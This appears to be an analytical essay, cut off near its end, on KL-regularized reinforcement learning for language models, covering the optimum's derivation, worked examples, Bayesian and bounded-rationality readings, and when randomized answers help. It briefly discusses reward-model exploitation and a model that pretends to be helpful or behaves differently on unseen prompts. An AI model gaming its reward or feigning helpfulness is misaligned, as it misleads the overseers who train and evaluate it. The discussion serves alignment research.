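# Is the KL-regularized optimum the behaviour we want from aligned models?

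## The KL penalty and the distribution it aims at

KL-regularized reinforcement learning trains a language model to score higher on a reward, which is some measure of answer quality. It also penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between their distributions over answers. A short formula gives the exact distribution that best balances reward and closeness to the earlier version. Researchers have defended the penalty for different reasons. Some of these reasons imply that this distribution is how a well-aligned model should behave. Others imply that it is a compromise with bad measurement or unstable training, and that a developer with better tools would aim for a different one.

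### Language models and rewards

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. For a fixed prompt, the model is therefore a distribution over answers, and the same prompt can produce different answers. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^113 continuations of just 24 tokens. That is too many to work through by hand, so the example here uses three answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

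Pretraining produces the first such distribution by adjusting a network until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) notes that the result is a strong predictor but not necessarily a helpful or safe assistant. Developers therefore usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, each answer receives a score, and training shifts probability toward the high-scoring ones. The KL penalty keeps the model near a base distribution, written π0, which is usually the pretrained model or the version fine-tuned on examples.

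In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people will choose when they compare several. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed labelers four continuations of a text at a time and fitted a reward model to their picks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the scores come from a program that checks the answer. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical case as a maths problem where the reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches the known solution and 0 if not.

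A learned reward is a proxy for the true reward (what the designers want), and the two can diverge early. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarize, the models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers nonetheless preferred these summaries to the human-written references. The researchers suspected that labelers rewarded copying because checking for it let them work quickly.

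### The objective and its optimum

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that if a developer maximizes only average reward, the best possible model gives the top-scoring answer every time. They call this distribution collapse. For example, if answers A, B and C earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the best model always says C.

The penalty changes that. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the trained model's probabilities π to the base model's:

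KL(π, π0) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π0(y)]

where the sum runs over all answers y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The average runs over the trained model's own answers, so, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, explains, the penalty is large where the trained model puts substantial probability on something the base model made unlikely. Dropping an answer is cheap by comparison. A model that never gives A, and keeps B and C in their old proportions, pays only 0.92 nats, even though A was the base model's favourite. In the other direction there is a hard wall: any probability at all on an answer with zero base probability makes the divergence infinite. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, adds that language models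 rarely assign exact zeros to tokens, but that the probability of a whole sequence can still be astronomically small.

The objective is to choose π so as to maximize

J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π, π0)

where E[r] is the average reward of the model's answers and β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of a nat.

The standard way to solve this uses a Lagrange multiplier, a device for maximizing something under a constraint; here the constraint is that the probabilities add up to 1. *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010) contains the derivation for control problems, and *Learning When to Think* (2026) repeats it for models that answer prompts. Write the multiplier as λ and form

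L = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π0(y)] − λ(Σ π(y) − 1)

Now differentiate with respect to the probability of one answer. The middle term contributes the logarithm plus 1, so setting the derivative to zero gives

r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π0(y)] − β − λ = 0

Solve for the logarithm and exponentiate:

π(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) × exp(−1 − λ/β)

The last factor does not contain y. It is the same number for every answer, and the constraint fixes it at whatever makes the total equal 1. Calling that number 1/Z,

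π⋆(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

This is the KL-regularized optimum. There is a second derivation that doubles as a check. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper behind a popular method that skips the separate reward model, rearranges the objective, which comes out as

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π, π⋆)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at most zero, with equality only when π equals π⋆. So π⋆ maximizes the objective, and any other model scores lower by exactly β times its divergence from π⋆.

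When two answers are compared, Z cancels, and the odds of one against the other are the base odds multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward. Adding a constant to every reward therefore does not change these odds. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. (Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to mean 0 and variance 1.) Answers with equal rewards keep their base odds. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) use this property in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* to distinguish this optimum from that of a rival training method.

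### Three answers, worked through

Take β = 1. The formula multiplies the base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 by exp(0), exp(1) and exp(2), which gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. These add up to 2.15, and dividing by that total gives about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Other values of β work the same way:

| β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL from base (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
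| base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

In the row for β = 1, the most common answer is B, even though C is the best. A model that always answered C would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of ln 10, about 2.30, for a net score of −0.30. The untouched base model scores 0.50 and the optimum scores 0.77, so the objective ranks a model that always gives the best answer below the base model. That ranking may be right if closeness to the base model is valuable in itself, but if closeness is only a safeguard, the penalty is too large, since it exceeds the entire reward for the best answer.

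As β grows, the exponents shrink toward zero and π⋆ returns to π0. As β shrinks toward zero, π⋆ concentrates on the answer with the highest reward, and if several answers tie, they share the probability in their base proportions. When β is exactly zero, every distribution over the tied answers scores the same, so the course of training determines which one the model reaches. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore analyses a coefficient that is vanishing but still positive. It finds that with no KL term, the model collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start.

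*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* stresses that the reward, the base model, and the type and strength of the regularizer jointly define the target. There is therefore no single KL-regularized optimum, and anyone who endorses one has to endorse a particular combination of these.

### What training reaches

The formula describes a target distribution, which a real training run may not reach. Korbak and colleagues separate defining the distribution a developer wants from approximating it, since either can fail while the other succeeds.

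Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap between a trained model and the KL-regularized optimum using a reward they knew exactly, a classifier's log odds that a text was a positive review. They drew many continuations from the base model and reweighted each by exp(r/β) to estimate the optimum's reward without any training. Their trained model fell significantly short of that estimate after 2 million continuations, the number in their main experiments, but longer training largely closed the gap. They could make this comparison only fairly near the base model. Further out, sampling enough continuations took too much compute, so they couldn't determine how closely training tracks the optimum at large divergences.

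The way the KL penalty is implemented can also change which distribution training aims at. Training has to estimate the KL term from samples, and Shah and colleagues examined two estimators, each placed either in the reward or in the loss, the quantity that the software differentiates. Only one of these four combinations gives the correct gradient on average. In another, the gradient of the penalty averages to zero, so setting β = 1 adds noise but, on average, no penalty. GRPO, one of the most popular training algorithms for language models, uses a third, which is also biased. Knowing β is therefore not enough to tell which distribution a training run was aiming at.

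Other errors keep the trained model closer to the base model. Nicolicioiu and colleagues observe that developers rarely train to convergence, so a model typically stays close to its starting point even without an explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly notes that stopping a run once the divergence reaches some limit is a form of implicit KL regularization. Wang and colleagues also point out that one set of parameters has to serve every prompt, so it cannot produce the ideal distribution for each separately.

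For these reasons, the behaviour of deployed models is weaker evidence of what the optimum is like. A chatbot may be varied and sensible because the optimum is, or because its developers stopped training long before reaching the optimum.

### Where the penalty came from

Before chat assistants existed, control theorists studied agents that maximize reward minus a penalty for deviating from a prior way of acting, an approach called KL control. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) extended it to networks that generate sequences, specifically melodies and molecules. They pretrained a network on data, froze a copy, and trained a second network on rewards such as rules of music theory, with a penalty for departing from the frozen copy. They wanted to preserve what the network had learned from data and keep its outputs diverse, and they also warned that hand-made rewards often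 "cannot be fully trusted".

In the simplest variant they compared, they only added the log-probability under the frozen network to the reward. The optimum is then deterministic. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the totals are −0.51 for A, −0.20 for B and −0.30 for C, so the best model gives B every time. The KL penalty includes this term plus the entropy of the trained model, a measure of how spread out its answers are. With the entropy included, the best model gives A with probability 0.28, B with 0.38 and C with 0.34.

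Ziegler and colleagues then applied the penalty to GPT-2 with a reward learned from people. They found that runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they let β vary so as to hit a chosen target:

e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2), new β = β(1 + 0.1e)

β rises by up to 2% per update when the divergence is above target and falls when it is below. The target is 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 for vividly descriptive ones. Ten nats is a large divergence, since it means that the tuned model's answers are, in geometric average, about 22,000 times as likely under the tuned model as under the base model.

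The controller affects how much meaning we should read into β. Ziegler and colleagues used β partly to make runs comparable, and nobody had to decide how much reward should offset one nat of divergence from the reference model. Later developers mostly went back to fixed values, and Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that some recent recipes have no KL term.

### Three readings of the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty: it acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the model in the range where the reward is valid, and in the style tasks it is part of the task definition. Researchers have since tried to separate these reasons, with mixed success.

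One view is that closeness to the base model is valuable in itself. The base distribution has properties worth keeping, such as fluency or a variety of answers, and training should shift it without replacing it. Korbak and colleagues hold a version of this view, in which the optimum is a Bayesian update of the base model. The "task definition" remark looks like another version, but it is ambiguous because closeness in the style tasks made up for a missing part of the reward. Labelers judged only style, and the researchers relied on the KL term for coherence and topicality. A developer who could score coherence well would not have needed the term for that.

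The penalty can therefore be read as a hedge against errors in the reward model. The reward model was trained on answers from near the base distribution and becomes unreliable further away, so the developer limits how far the trained model can move from that distribution. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) lists this as one of two purposes of its KL term. Wang and colleagues treat closeness to the base distribution only as a safeguard, and say it can suppress valuable improvement and "hide the deeper question of what objective should be optimized".

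The penalty may instead be an aid to training, useful for reaching a good model whatever that model turns out to be. The other purpose given in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, to encourage exploration and deter the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output, partly fits this view. Shah and colleagues found that the penalty can steady asynchronous training, in which the model learns from answers produced by slightly outdated copies of it. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) adds that regularization limits forgetting, the loss of broad knowledge during training on a narrow task. Limiting forgetting fits better as an aid to training than as a reason to want closeness for its own sake. Practising algebra can make a model worse at French because one network handles both, but nothing in the formula would cause this, since the derivation above treats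 every prompt separately.

Results on the best value of β give only limited evidence for choosing between these readings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, found that coefficients of 0 and 2 both did poorly in human ratings and that values around 0.01 to 0.02 did best, but all three readings predict a best value somewhere in the middle. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) provides more useful evidence. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, performance held up better, and at small β it was higher than with the smaller model. This fits the hedge reading, which predicts that a better reward model needs a smaller penalty. But the comparison used benchmark scores, which would probably not show whether people also value closeness for other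 reasons, such as variety.

### The perfect-reward question

A thought experiment separates the readings more cleanly. Suppose the reward were exactly right. Would we keep the penalty?

If the reward were perfect, whether we would still want the KL-regularized optimum π⋆ would depend on what the penalty is for. If the penalty is a hedge against errors in the reward, we would not want π⋆, because there would be no errors to hedge against. If it is an aid to training, a developer might keep it during the run but would lower β to zero by the end if possible, because the penalized optimum was never the goal. Only someone who values closeness to the reference model for its own sake would still aim at π⋆ at the end of training. Korbak and colleagues would still want a full distribution. They write that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one answer were truly the best, we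 would not want the model to generate only that answer. In a footnote, they concede that there is a case for wanting just the single best output in tasks like translation and summarization, though they see benefits in a full distribution even there.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives a different reason to keep the penalty, which is that some goals are not meant to be maximized without limit. Someone who asks for a world with more of some property than ours is not asking for as much of it as possible, and the penalty stops the model from going to that extreme. But a perfect reward would level off once there was enough of the property, so this is again an argument for hedging against an imperfect reward.

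The word "perfect" has a more important ambiguity. A perfect reward could give each answer the score it deserves on its own, or it could be perfect for the model's whole pattern of answers. The rewards in RLHF and RLVR, as described above, score single answers. Average reward is the sum of each answer's probability times its score, so it cannot include a preference about the pattern.

When a user asks for a fair coin flip, "heads" and "tails" are equally good answers, so a perfect single-answer reward gives both the same score. A model that always outputs "heads" therefore gets the maximum reward, even though its flips aren't fair. With a KL penalty, the optimum instead keeps the base model's proportions, because the rewards are equal. It is fair only if the base model outputs "heads" half the time. If the base model outputs "heads" 80% of the time, so does the optimum, for any positive β.

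When a reward is perfect only for single answers, there can be good reason to add a further term to the objective. A reward that is perfect for whole patterns of answers already counts everything worth having in the pattern, so a further penalty could only pull the model away from the best one. The case for wanting the KL-regularized optimum for its own sake therefore depends on the fairly specific claim that what single-answer rewards leave out has roughly the form of a KL divergence from this particular base distribution, weighted by this particular β.

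## The argument that the optimum is a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues give a general reason to want the KL-regularized optimum for its own sake. They argue that fitting a language model to human preferences is a problem of Bayesian inference (revising prior probabilities in light of evidence) and that this optimum is the solution. If they are right, the KL penalty follows from probability theory, and a developer should keep it even with a perfect reward.

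### From reward to posterior

The argument starts from the distribution collapse that pure reward maximization causes. Better exploration would not prevent it, since a training run that tried every answer equally often would still settle on the top-scoring one. Korbak and colleagues blame treating the model as a policy, a rule for choosing the best action. They think of it instead as a generative model, which should produce varied text.

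This premise needs a qualification, because maximizing reward forces a single answer only when one answer is uniquely best. An informal online version of the paper describes a model that earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. It ended up repeating "Paris" as often as it could, even though one mention earned the full reward and a huge variety of texts would have scored just as well. The training process therefore caused a collapse that the objective didn't require.

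The next premise is that collapse would be bad even with a perfect reward. The argument depends mostly on this premise but gives it rather little support. Korbak and colleagues mention two benefits of a full distribution. It lets people measure the model's uncertainty, and it lets them draw many outputs and compare them, which works better than taking the single most likely output because that output is often poor. Both benefits are compatible with giving the user one answer at the end. The second also concerns the most likely output, which need not be the one with the highest reward.

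Then comes the mathematical step. Bayes' theorem makes a posterior probability proportional to a prior times a likelihood, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. The KL-regularized optimum is proportional to π0(y) exp(r(y)/β), so it has this form if π0 is the prior and exp(r/β) is the likelihood. To supply the evidence, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no "optimality variable" O and define

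P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y))

which requires that no reward exceed zero. In their example, r(y) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. The posterior is then the base model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

In the three-answer example from the previous section, subtracting 2 from every reward gives A, B and C rewards of −2, −1 and 0 and leaves the optimum unchanged. With β = 1, their likelihoods are 0.14, 0.37 and 1. If we draw answers from the base model and keep each one with probability equal to its likelihood, we keep about 29% of them. A, B and C make up 28%, 38% and 34% of the answers we keep, the same shares as in the KL-regularized optimum.

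Korbak and colleagues also derive the training objective from this picture. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so for any model π

ln P(O = 1) = ln Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)) ≥ Σ π(y) ln[π0(y) exp(r(y))/π(y)] = E[r] − KL(π, π0)

The right-hand side is the KL-regularized objective with β = 1, so in the example no model can score above ln P(O = 1), which is −1.23. The previous section showed that a model falls short of this bound by its divergence from π⋆, which is now the posterior. Maximizing the objective is therefore variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution one can represent.

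### Choosing a target and approximating it

The most useful part of the paper may be its separation of modelling (choosing a target distribution) from inference (approximating it). A developer who wants a chatbot never to curse can define a target that gives cursing texts zero probability and keeps all other texts in the same proportions as the base model. The developer can sample from this target without any training, by drawing texts from the base model and discarding those that contain a curse. A developer could therefore check whether a target captures what people want before paying for a training run.

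Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that KL-regularized training works because it brings the model close to a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. They say that reinforcement learning degenerates without the KL penalty, while generative distributional control (GDC) gets results comparable to KL-regularized training by minimizing a divergence from a target in a way that isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning. This is decent evidence that having a target distribution helps, but it doesn't show that a developer should choose this particular one. The claim about degeneration also looks weaker now that some recent training recipes have dropped the KL term, although those runs may stop long before they would collapse.

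The inference reading also makes the KL divergence less special. Gottwald and Braun (2020) point out in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* that many other error measures have their minimum at the same target. GDC, for instance, averages over the target's answers, while KL-regularized training averages over the model's own. The choice between them matters when the model can't match the target exactly. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), cites evidence that the two directions of KL divergence trade off alignment and diversity differently.

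### Whether the reward is evidence of anything

The algebra works for any reward with a maximum, whether or not the reward is sensible. If a developer rewards answers for being short, the optimum is a posterior given a "success" variable whose probability falls with length. So the Bayesian form doesn't by itself make the target a good one; exp(r/β) would also have to be the probability of something worth conditioning on. Lambert teaches the same formula under the more neutral name "reward-tilted reference".

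The success variable comes from control as inference, a framework that treats choosing an action as inferring which action was taken, given that things went well. Gottwald and Braun explain why the framework uses an artificial variable. An agent that conditioned directly on its most desired outcome would choose goals by desirability alone, ignoring whether it could reach them. Conditioning on "success", with a probability that depends on how good each outcome is, lets the agent weigh both. This is a sensible device for planning, but nobody observes the success variable; the designer stipulates it and its probabilities.

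In RLHF, the reward usually comes from comparisons, and that creates a specific problem. The standard Bradley-Terry model gives every answer a positive strength and, as Lambert sets out, makes the probability that a judge prefers answer i to answer j equal to

exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j))

The exponentiated reward is the strength of the evidence for an answer. It is meaningful only relative to the values for other answers, and it has no upper limit, whereas a probability can't exceed 1.

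*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives the reward that would make the optimum a true conditional. If an answer is "good" when a judge would prefer it to a reference answer, the right reward is the log-probability of being good, ln σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the logistic function and r_ref is the reference answer's reward. For two answers that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, the raw reward with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the better one by about 10, while the corrected reward multiplies them by 1.01. In the three-answer example, if B is the reference, the corrected optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.42, 0.39 and 0.19, so A is now the most common answer.

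Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained models to be both helpful and harmless. The corrected reward did substantially better than the raw one at every level of divergence they compared. But it also flattens out for high-scoring answers, which leaves less to gain from exploiting errors in the reward model. We therefore can't tell from its success whether conditioning is the right ideal.

*BRAIn* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion about raw rewards. It assumes that an answer's probability of being good is proportional to its Bradley-Terry strength, which makes the ordinary KL-regularized optimum exactly the posterior. The same comparisons can therefore yield two different posteriors, depending on what "good" means, and the comparison data don't show which one people should want.

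Some rewards don't correspond to any clear condition. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues contrast a reward for having a cat in a camera's view with a reward for how beautiful raters find the image. Training on beauty might amount to conditioning on a more beautiful world, on a particular rater's taste, or on a sycophantic human seeking that rater's approval. They suggest asking people for the probability that an output has a definite property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. If that isn't possible, they recommend at least bounding the reward, which limits the size of the update.

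### What sets β

Bayes' theorem has no adjustable exponent. Korbak and colleagues set β = 1 in their derivation and note that the reward can absorb any other value. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues raise the probability that a response is good to the power 1/β and describe this as controlling the strength of the update. But changing the exponent changes the evidence being conditioned on, so with β = 0.5 the optimum conditions on two independent successes instead of one.

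The coefficients developers use imply far stronger evidence than that. A commenter on Hubinger and colleagues' work guessed that practical penalties are like pretending to have seen each training example 50 times. The InstructGPT paper's best coefficients, about 0.01 to 0.02, correspond to exponents of 50 to 100. Suppose the rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale and people prefer one answer to another 60% of the time. With β = 0.02, the optimum multiplies the odds between those answers by 1.5^50, or more than 600 million. A change that large is hard to defend as a response to a 60–40 split, though real training runs may stop well short of the optimum.

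*BRAIn* contains one possible way to set β. Its preference model has a temperature, which measures how noisy judges are for a given difference in reward, and the posterior formula uses this temperature in place of β. Noisier judges would then justify a smaller update, as noisier evidence should. But how consistently judges agree is a poor measure of how much a difference matters. For example, nearly everyone prefers a letter without a typo, but only mildly.

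When a program checks the answers, the Bayesian reading supports a smaller penalty than the usual formula does. Suppose half of the base model's answers to a maths problem are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The KL-regularized optimum with β = 1 is right 73% of the time. Conditioning on correctness would make it right every time and keep the correct answers in their base proportions to one another. The optimum approaches this conditional distribution as β shrinks to zero, so a substantial penalty doesn't help anyone who wants the true conditional.

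Korbak's thesis also describes alignment as a continual process in which the posterior from one stage of training becomes the prior for the next. This is good Bayesian practice if each stage brings new evidence. But a developer who repeats a stage with the same reward, using the latest model as the new base, counts the same evidence again. Two such rounds have the same optimum as one round with half the β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

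### A prior over what people write

In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, a prior is a measure of how plausible each hypothesis is, whereas a pretrained model's π0 measures how likely each text is to appear, not whether someone should write it.

Suppose 90% of the base model's answers to some question repeat a popular mistake and 10% are correct. Raters accept the mistake 20% of the time and the correct answer every time. Conditioning on acceptance with β = 1 gives the mistake a weight of 0.18 and the correct answer a weight of 0.10, so the model repeats the mistake 64% of the time. That is the right prediction of how often an answer drawn from the base model and accepted by a rater will be the mistake. But repeating the mistake that often is a bad way to answer the original question, since the raters' verdicts already show which answer is better.

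A Bayesian decision-maker would have a prior over facts, such as which answer is correct, and update it using the raters' verdicts and perhaps the popularity of each answer. They would then give the answer with the highest expected value. The KL-regularized optimum instead puts the prior directly on the answers, so a popular answer gets extra probability whether or not its popularity is evidence of its quality.

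Korbak's thesis defends the human prior on other grounds. He considers the objection that we should move away from human text if we had the right reward, and replies that "we will never be certain if we have the right reward function". Staying near human text might also keep a model's reasoning understandable to people and stop it from acting in ways no human would think of. These may be good reasons to keep the penalty, but they depend on the reward being uncertain, so they don't support the 2022 paper's stronger claim about a perfect reward.

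### Predictor or decision-maker

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic thought that developers should often aim for a deterministic model that gives whatever output looks best given its beliefs. The critic regarded closeness to web text as a hack, and an odd standard for variety even when someone wants ten varied attempts at a problem. The critic thought it would be better to reward each attempt for solving the problem given that the earlier ones failed. The critic instead justified using a KL penalty as a way to keep the model exploring and to change it slowly enough for the reward model to remain accurate.

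Another participant replied that it matters a great deal that the trained model is some conditional version of the original. People may never learn to give good feedback on whether a model answers difficult questions truthfully. If they want a model that predicts the world well, staying close to the data is a principled aim, because the feedback then only selects which part of the learned distribution to draw from.

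A defender of the paper suggested that the dispute depends on what a language model is for. Closeness to the original distribution might be valuable in itself if the model is a store of human knowledge and common sense that people consult, but it may have only instrumental value if the model is a decision-maker and text is just a means of building it. Another reader compared a weather forecaster, who should spread probability over several outcomes, with someone who knows the shortest path through a maze and should simply take it. A model that searches the web and runs programs for a user looks more like the person in the maze.

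The point about feedback on truth is again an argument about imperfect rewards. The point about prediction holds even with a perfect reward, but it applies only when a user wants to know what text would appear under some condition. Most people who ask for medical advice or working code don't want to know that.

Hubinger and colleagues develop the predictor view in the most detail. They hope to use a model to predict what humans would write under chosen conditions, and they worry that reinforcement learning might turn it into an agent with goals. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF produces a predictor of some conditional distribution. They think a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true if the Bayesian result held in practice. Korbak's thesis distinguishes the hypothesis from the Bayesian result, a theorem that covers only the optimum.

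Even at the optimum, the theorem also leaves open what computation produces the outputs, because it describes only their probabilities. An agent that deliberately imitated the posterior would have the same output distribution as a predictor on the training prompts but might behave differently on other prompts. Hubinger and colleagues recognize the related problem that a reward for helpfulness could yield a model that predicts a very helpful AI or one that predicts an AI pretending to be helpful.

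### Paying to depart from habit

The same formula can also be derived without using evidence. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from the fact that finding the best option takes effort. An antelope that considered every escape route before running would be eaten before it finished. They model a decision as a change from habitual choice probabilities to new ones, and penalize the agent for the change.

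The form of the penalty for narrowing down a set of options follows from three assumptions: it depends only on how probable the remaining options were, it is larger when they were less probable, and it is the same whether the narrowing happens in one step or two. Only a logarithm satisfies all three, so each halving of the remaining options' total probability adds the same penalty. An agent that maximizes expected utility minus this penalty chooses each option with probability proportional to its habitual probability times exp(utility/β), where β is the penalty's coefficient (Ortega and Braun write β for its inverse). This distribution is the KL-regularized optimum, with the base distribution as habit.

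*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) connects the two foundations by treating Bayesian updating as the case in which the utility is a log-likelihood. But Gottwald and Braun warn that the formulas can be the same while the motivations differ. The bounded-rationality formulation describes a trade-off between performance and cost. The Bayesian formulation is a method for computing a posterior, and although its objective can also be split into two competing terms, the trade-off between them isn't the reason for using it. A reason to accept one formulation is therefore not automatically a reason to accept the other.

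Ortega and Braun don't derive a universal value for β either. They compare flipping a bit stored in the position of a gas molecule with flipping one stored in the direction a train faces. Both flips change the same amount of information, but turning the train takes far more work, so the exchange rate between information and effort depends on the system. They also relate β to a search in which an agent draws options at random and keeps the best so far, where more draws correspond to a smaller penalty. In one of their examples, with values from 1 to 10 and 0.02 subtracted for each draw, the agent does best to stop after about 35 draws.

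This account fits a developer who samples from the base model and discards the failures. In the three-answer example, each accepted answer takes about 3.4 draws on average. The account fits a trained model much less well. Generating a token takes the same computation however far the model's probabilities are from the base model's, so the divergence doesn't measure how much computation the model uses to answer. Training does take computation, but the developer only has to do it once. Gottwald and Braun add that a measure of this form depends only on the starting and final distributions, not on how the agent gets from one to the other.

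Ortega and Braun call their framework both descriptive and prescriptive. It prescribes how an agent with limited resources should choose, and as those resources grow, the formula approaches choosing the best option. If the antelope could see the best escape route without effort, it should take that route rather than keep to its habits. Likewise, if a trained model can give the best answer without using more resources, this theory provides no reason to keep the penalty.

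## Whether an aligned model should answer at random or give its best answer

Korbak and colleagues hold that a model should not always give the top-scoring answer, even when the reward is perfect. But under standard decision theory, if a model answers once and each answer has a fixed value, some single answer is at least as good as any random mixture. The case for wanting a spread of answers therefore depends on one of those conditions failing, as happens in several common situations.

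### Why mixing does not raise the average

A model's expected reward, Σ π(y) r(y), is an average of the rewards weighted by the model's probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest reward. In the running example, where A, B and C earn 0, 1 and 2, a model that sometimes answers A or B averages less than the 2 it would earn by always answering C.

Being unsure which answer is best isn't a reason for a model to answer at random. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in one answer to a factual question and 40% in another. If its confidence is accurate, always giving the first answer makes it right 60% of the time. Choosing between them at random in proportion to its confidence makes it right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

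*Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) puts the argument in a general form. A measure of value is convex if a random mix of two options is never worth more than the average of their separate values, weighted by their probabilities. Expected utility is convex, so anyone who thinks randomizing is strictly better needs a measure of value that is not convex.

Under the KL-regularized objective, the best mixture of answers in the running example scores higher than any single answer. But that advantage comes entirely from the KL penalty, so it can't be a reason for adopting the penalty. The reason has to be something people want that a spread of answers provides.

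### Two users' tastes and two draws

Suppose 60% of users like only answer A and the other 40% like only answer B. The model can't tell which kind of user it is answering, and a user is satisfied if they like at least one of the model's answers.

| What the model does | Satisfied after one draw | Satisfied after two draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always gives A | 60% | 60% |
| Draws independently, 60% A and 40% B | 52% | 76% |
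| Gives one of each | not possible | 100% |

With one draw, randomizing satisfies eight percentage points fewer users than giving the best answer. With two, a user who likes A is disappointed only if both draws are B (16%), and a user who likes B only if both are A (36%), so 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 76% of users are satisfied. Independent sampling now does better than repeating the best answer, but the second draw is wasted whenever it matches the first.

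For two draws, the best independent mixture happens to be 60/40. For three, it gives A about 55% of the time, and it approaches 50/50 as the number of draws grows. So the right amount of randomness depends on how often the user will ask, which the base distribution doesn't reflect.

A user might instead keep asking until an answer suits them. If the model draws each answer independently, the average wait is shortest when it gives each answer with probability proportional to the square root of the share of users who like it. Scientific American's *Face Value* describes the same rule for airport screening, where a traveller nine times as likely to be a terrorist should get three times as many checks. In the A/B example, this rule takes 1.98 draws on average, against 2 for 60/40 sampling. Giving A first and then B takes only 1.4 on average.

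Randomness substitutes for memory here, and Icard shows that this holds quite generally. In one example, a driver will meet 35 stop signs, each with a 10% chance of a hidden patrol officer. A ticket costs 20, and stopping K times costs 1.1^K in wear on the car. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip 3, for an expected cost of about 27.1, but a driver who can't remember earlier stops can't follow it. For that driver, skipping at random 10% of the time has an expected cost of about 27.4, compared with 28.1 for always stopping and 71 for always skipping.

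Language models are often in the forgetful driver's position. When a program requests ten solutions in parallel, for example, no copy of the model has access to what the others wrote. If the attempts share a context, though, the model can take earlier attempts into account, as the critic in the forum exchange wanted. And if the model can ask users which kind of answer they like, it can satisfy each of them with a single answer.

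### Rewarding a set of answers

No reward on single answers can express what the second draw is worth. If p is the probability of A, two independent draws satisfy a share of users equal to

0.4 + 1.2p − p²

The expected value of any single-answer reward is a straight line in p. To match this curve at p = 0 and p = 1, the line must equal 0.4 and 0.6 at those points, so at p = 0.6 it equals 0.52, whereas the curve's value is 0.76.

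*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) defines set reinforcement learning as training on objectives that score several independent draws together and that no single-answer reward can reproduce for every model. Averaging the draws' separate rewards is ordinary reinforcement learning, so it doesn't qualify. The paper's objective multiplies a set's average reward by a measure of the set's diversity. Every answer in the set gets the same learning signal, so training can reinforce an unusual attempt that failed if its set scored well. In simulated navigation tasks and tests of algorithmic creativity, models trained this way solved more problems when allowed several attempts.

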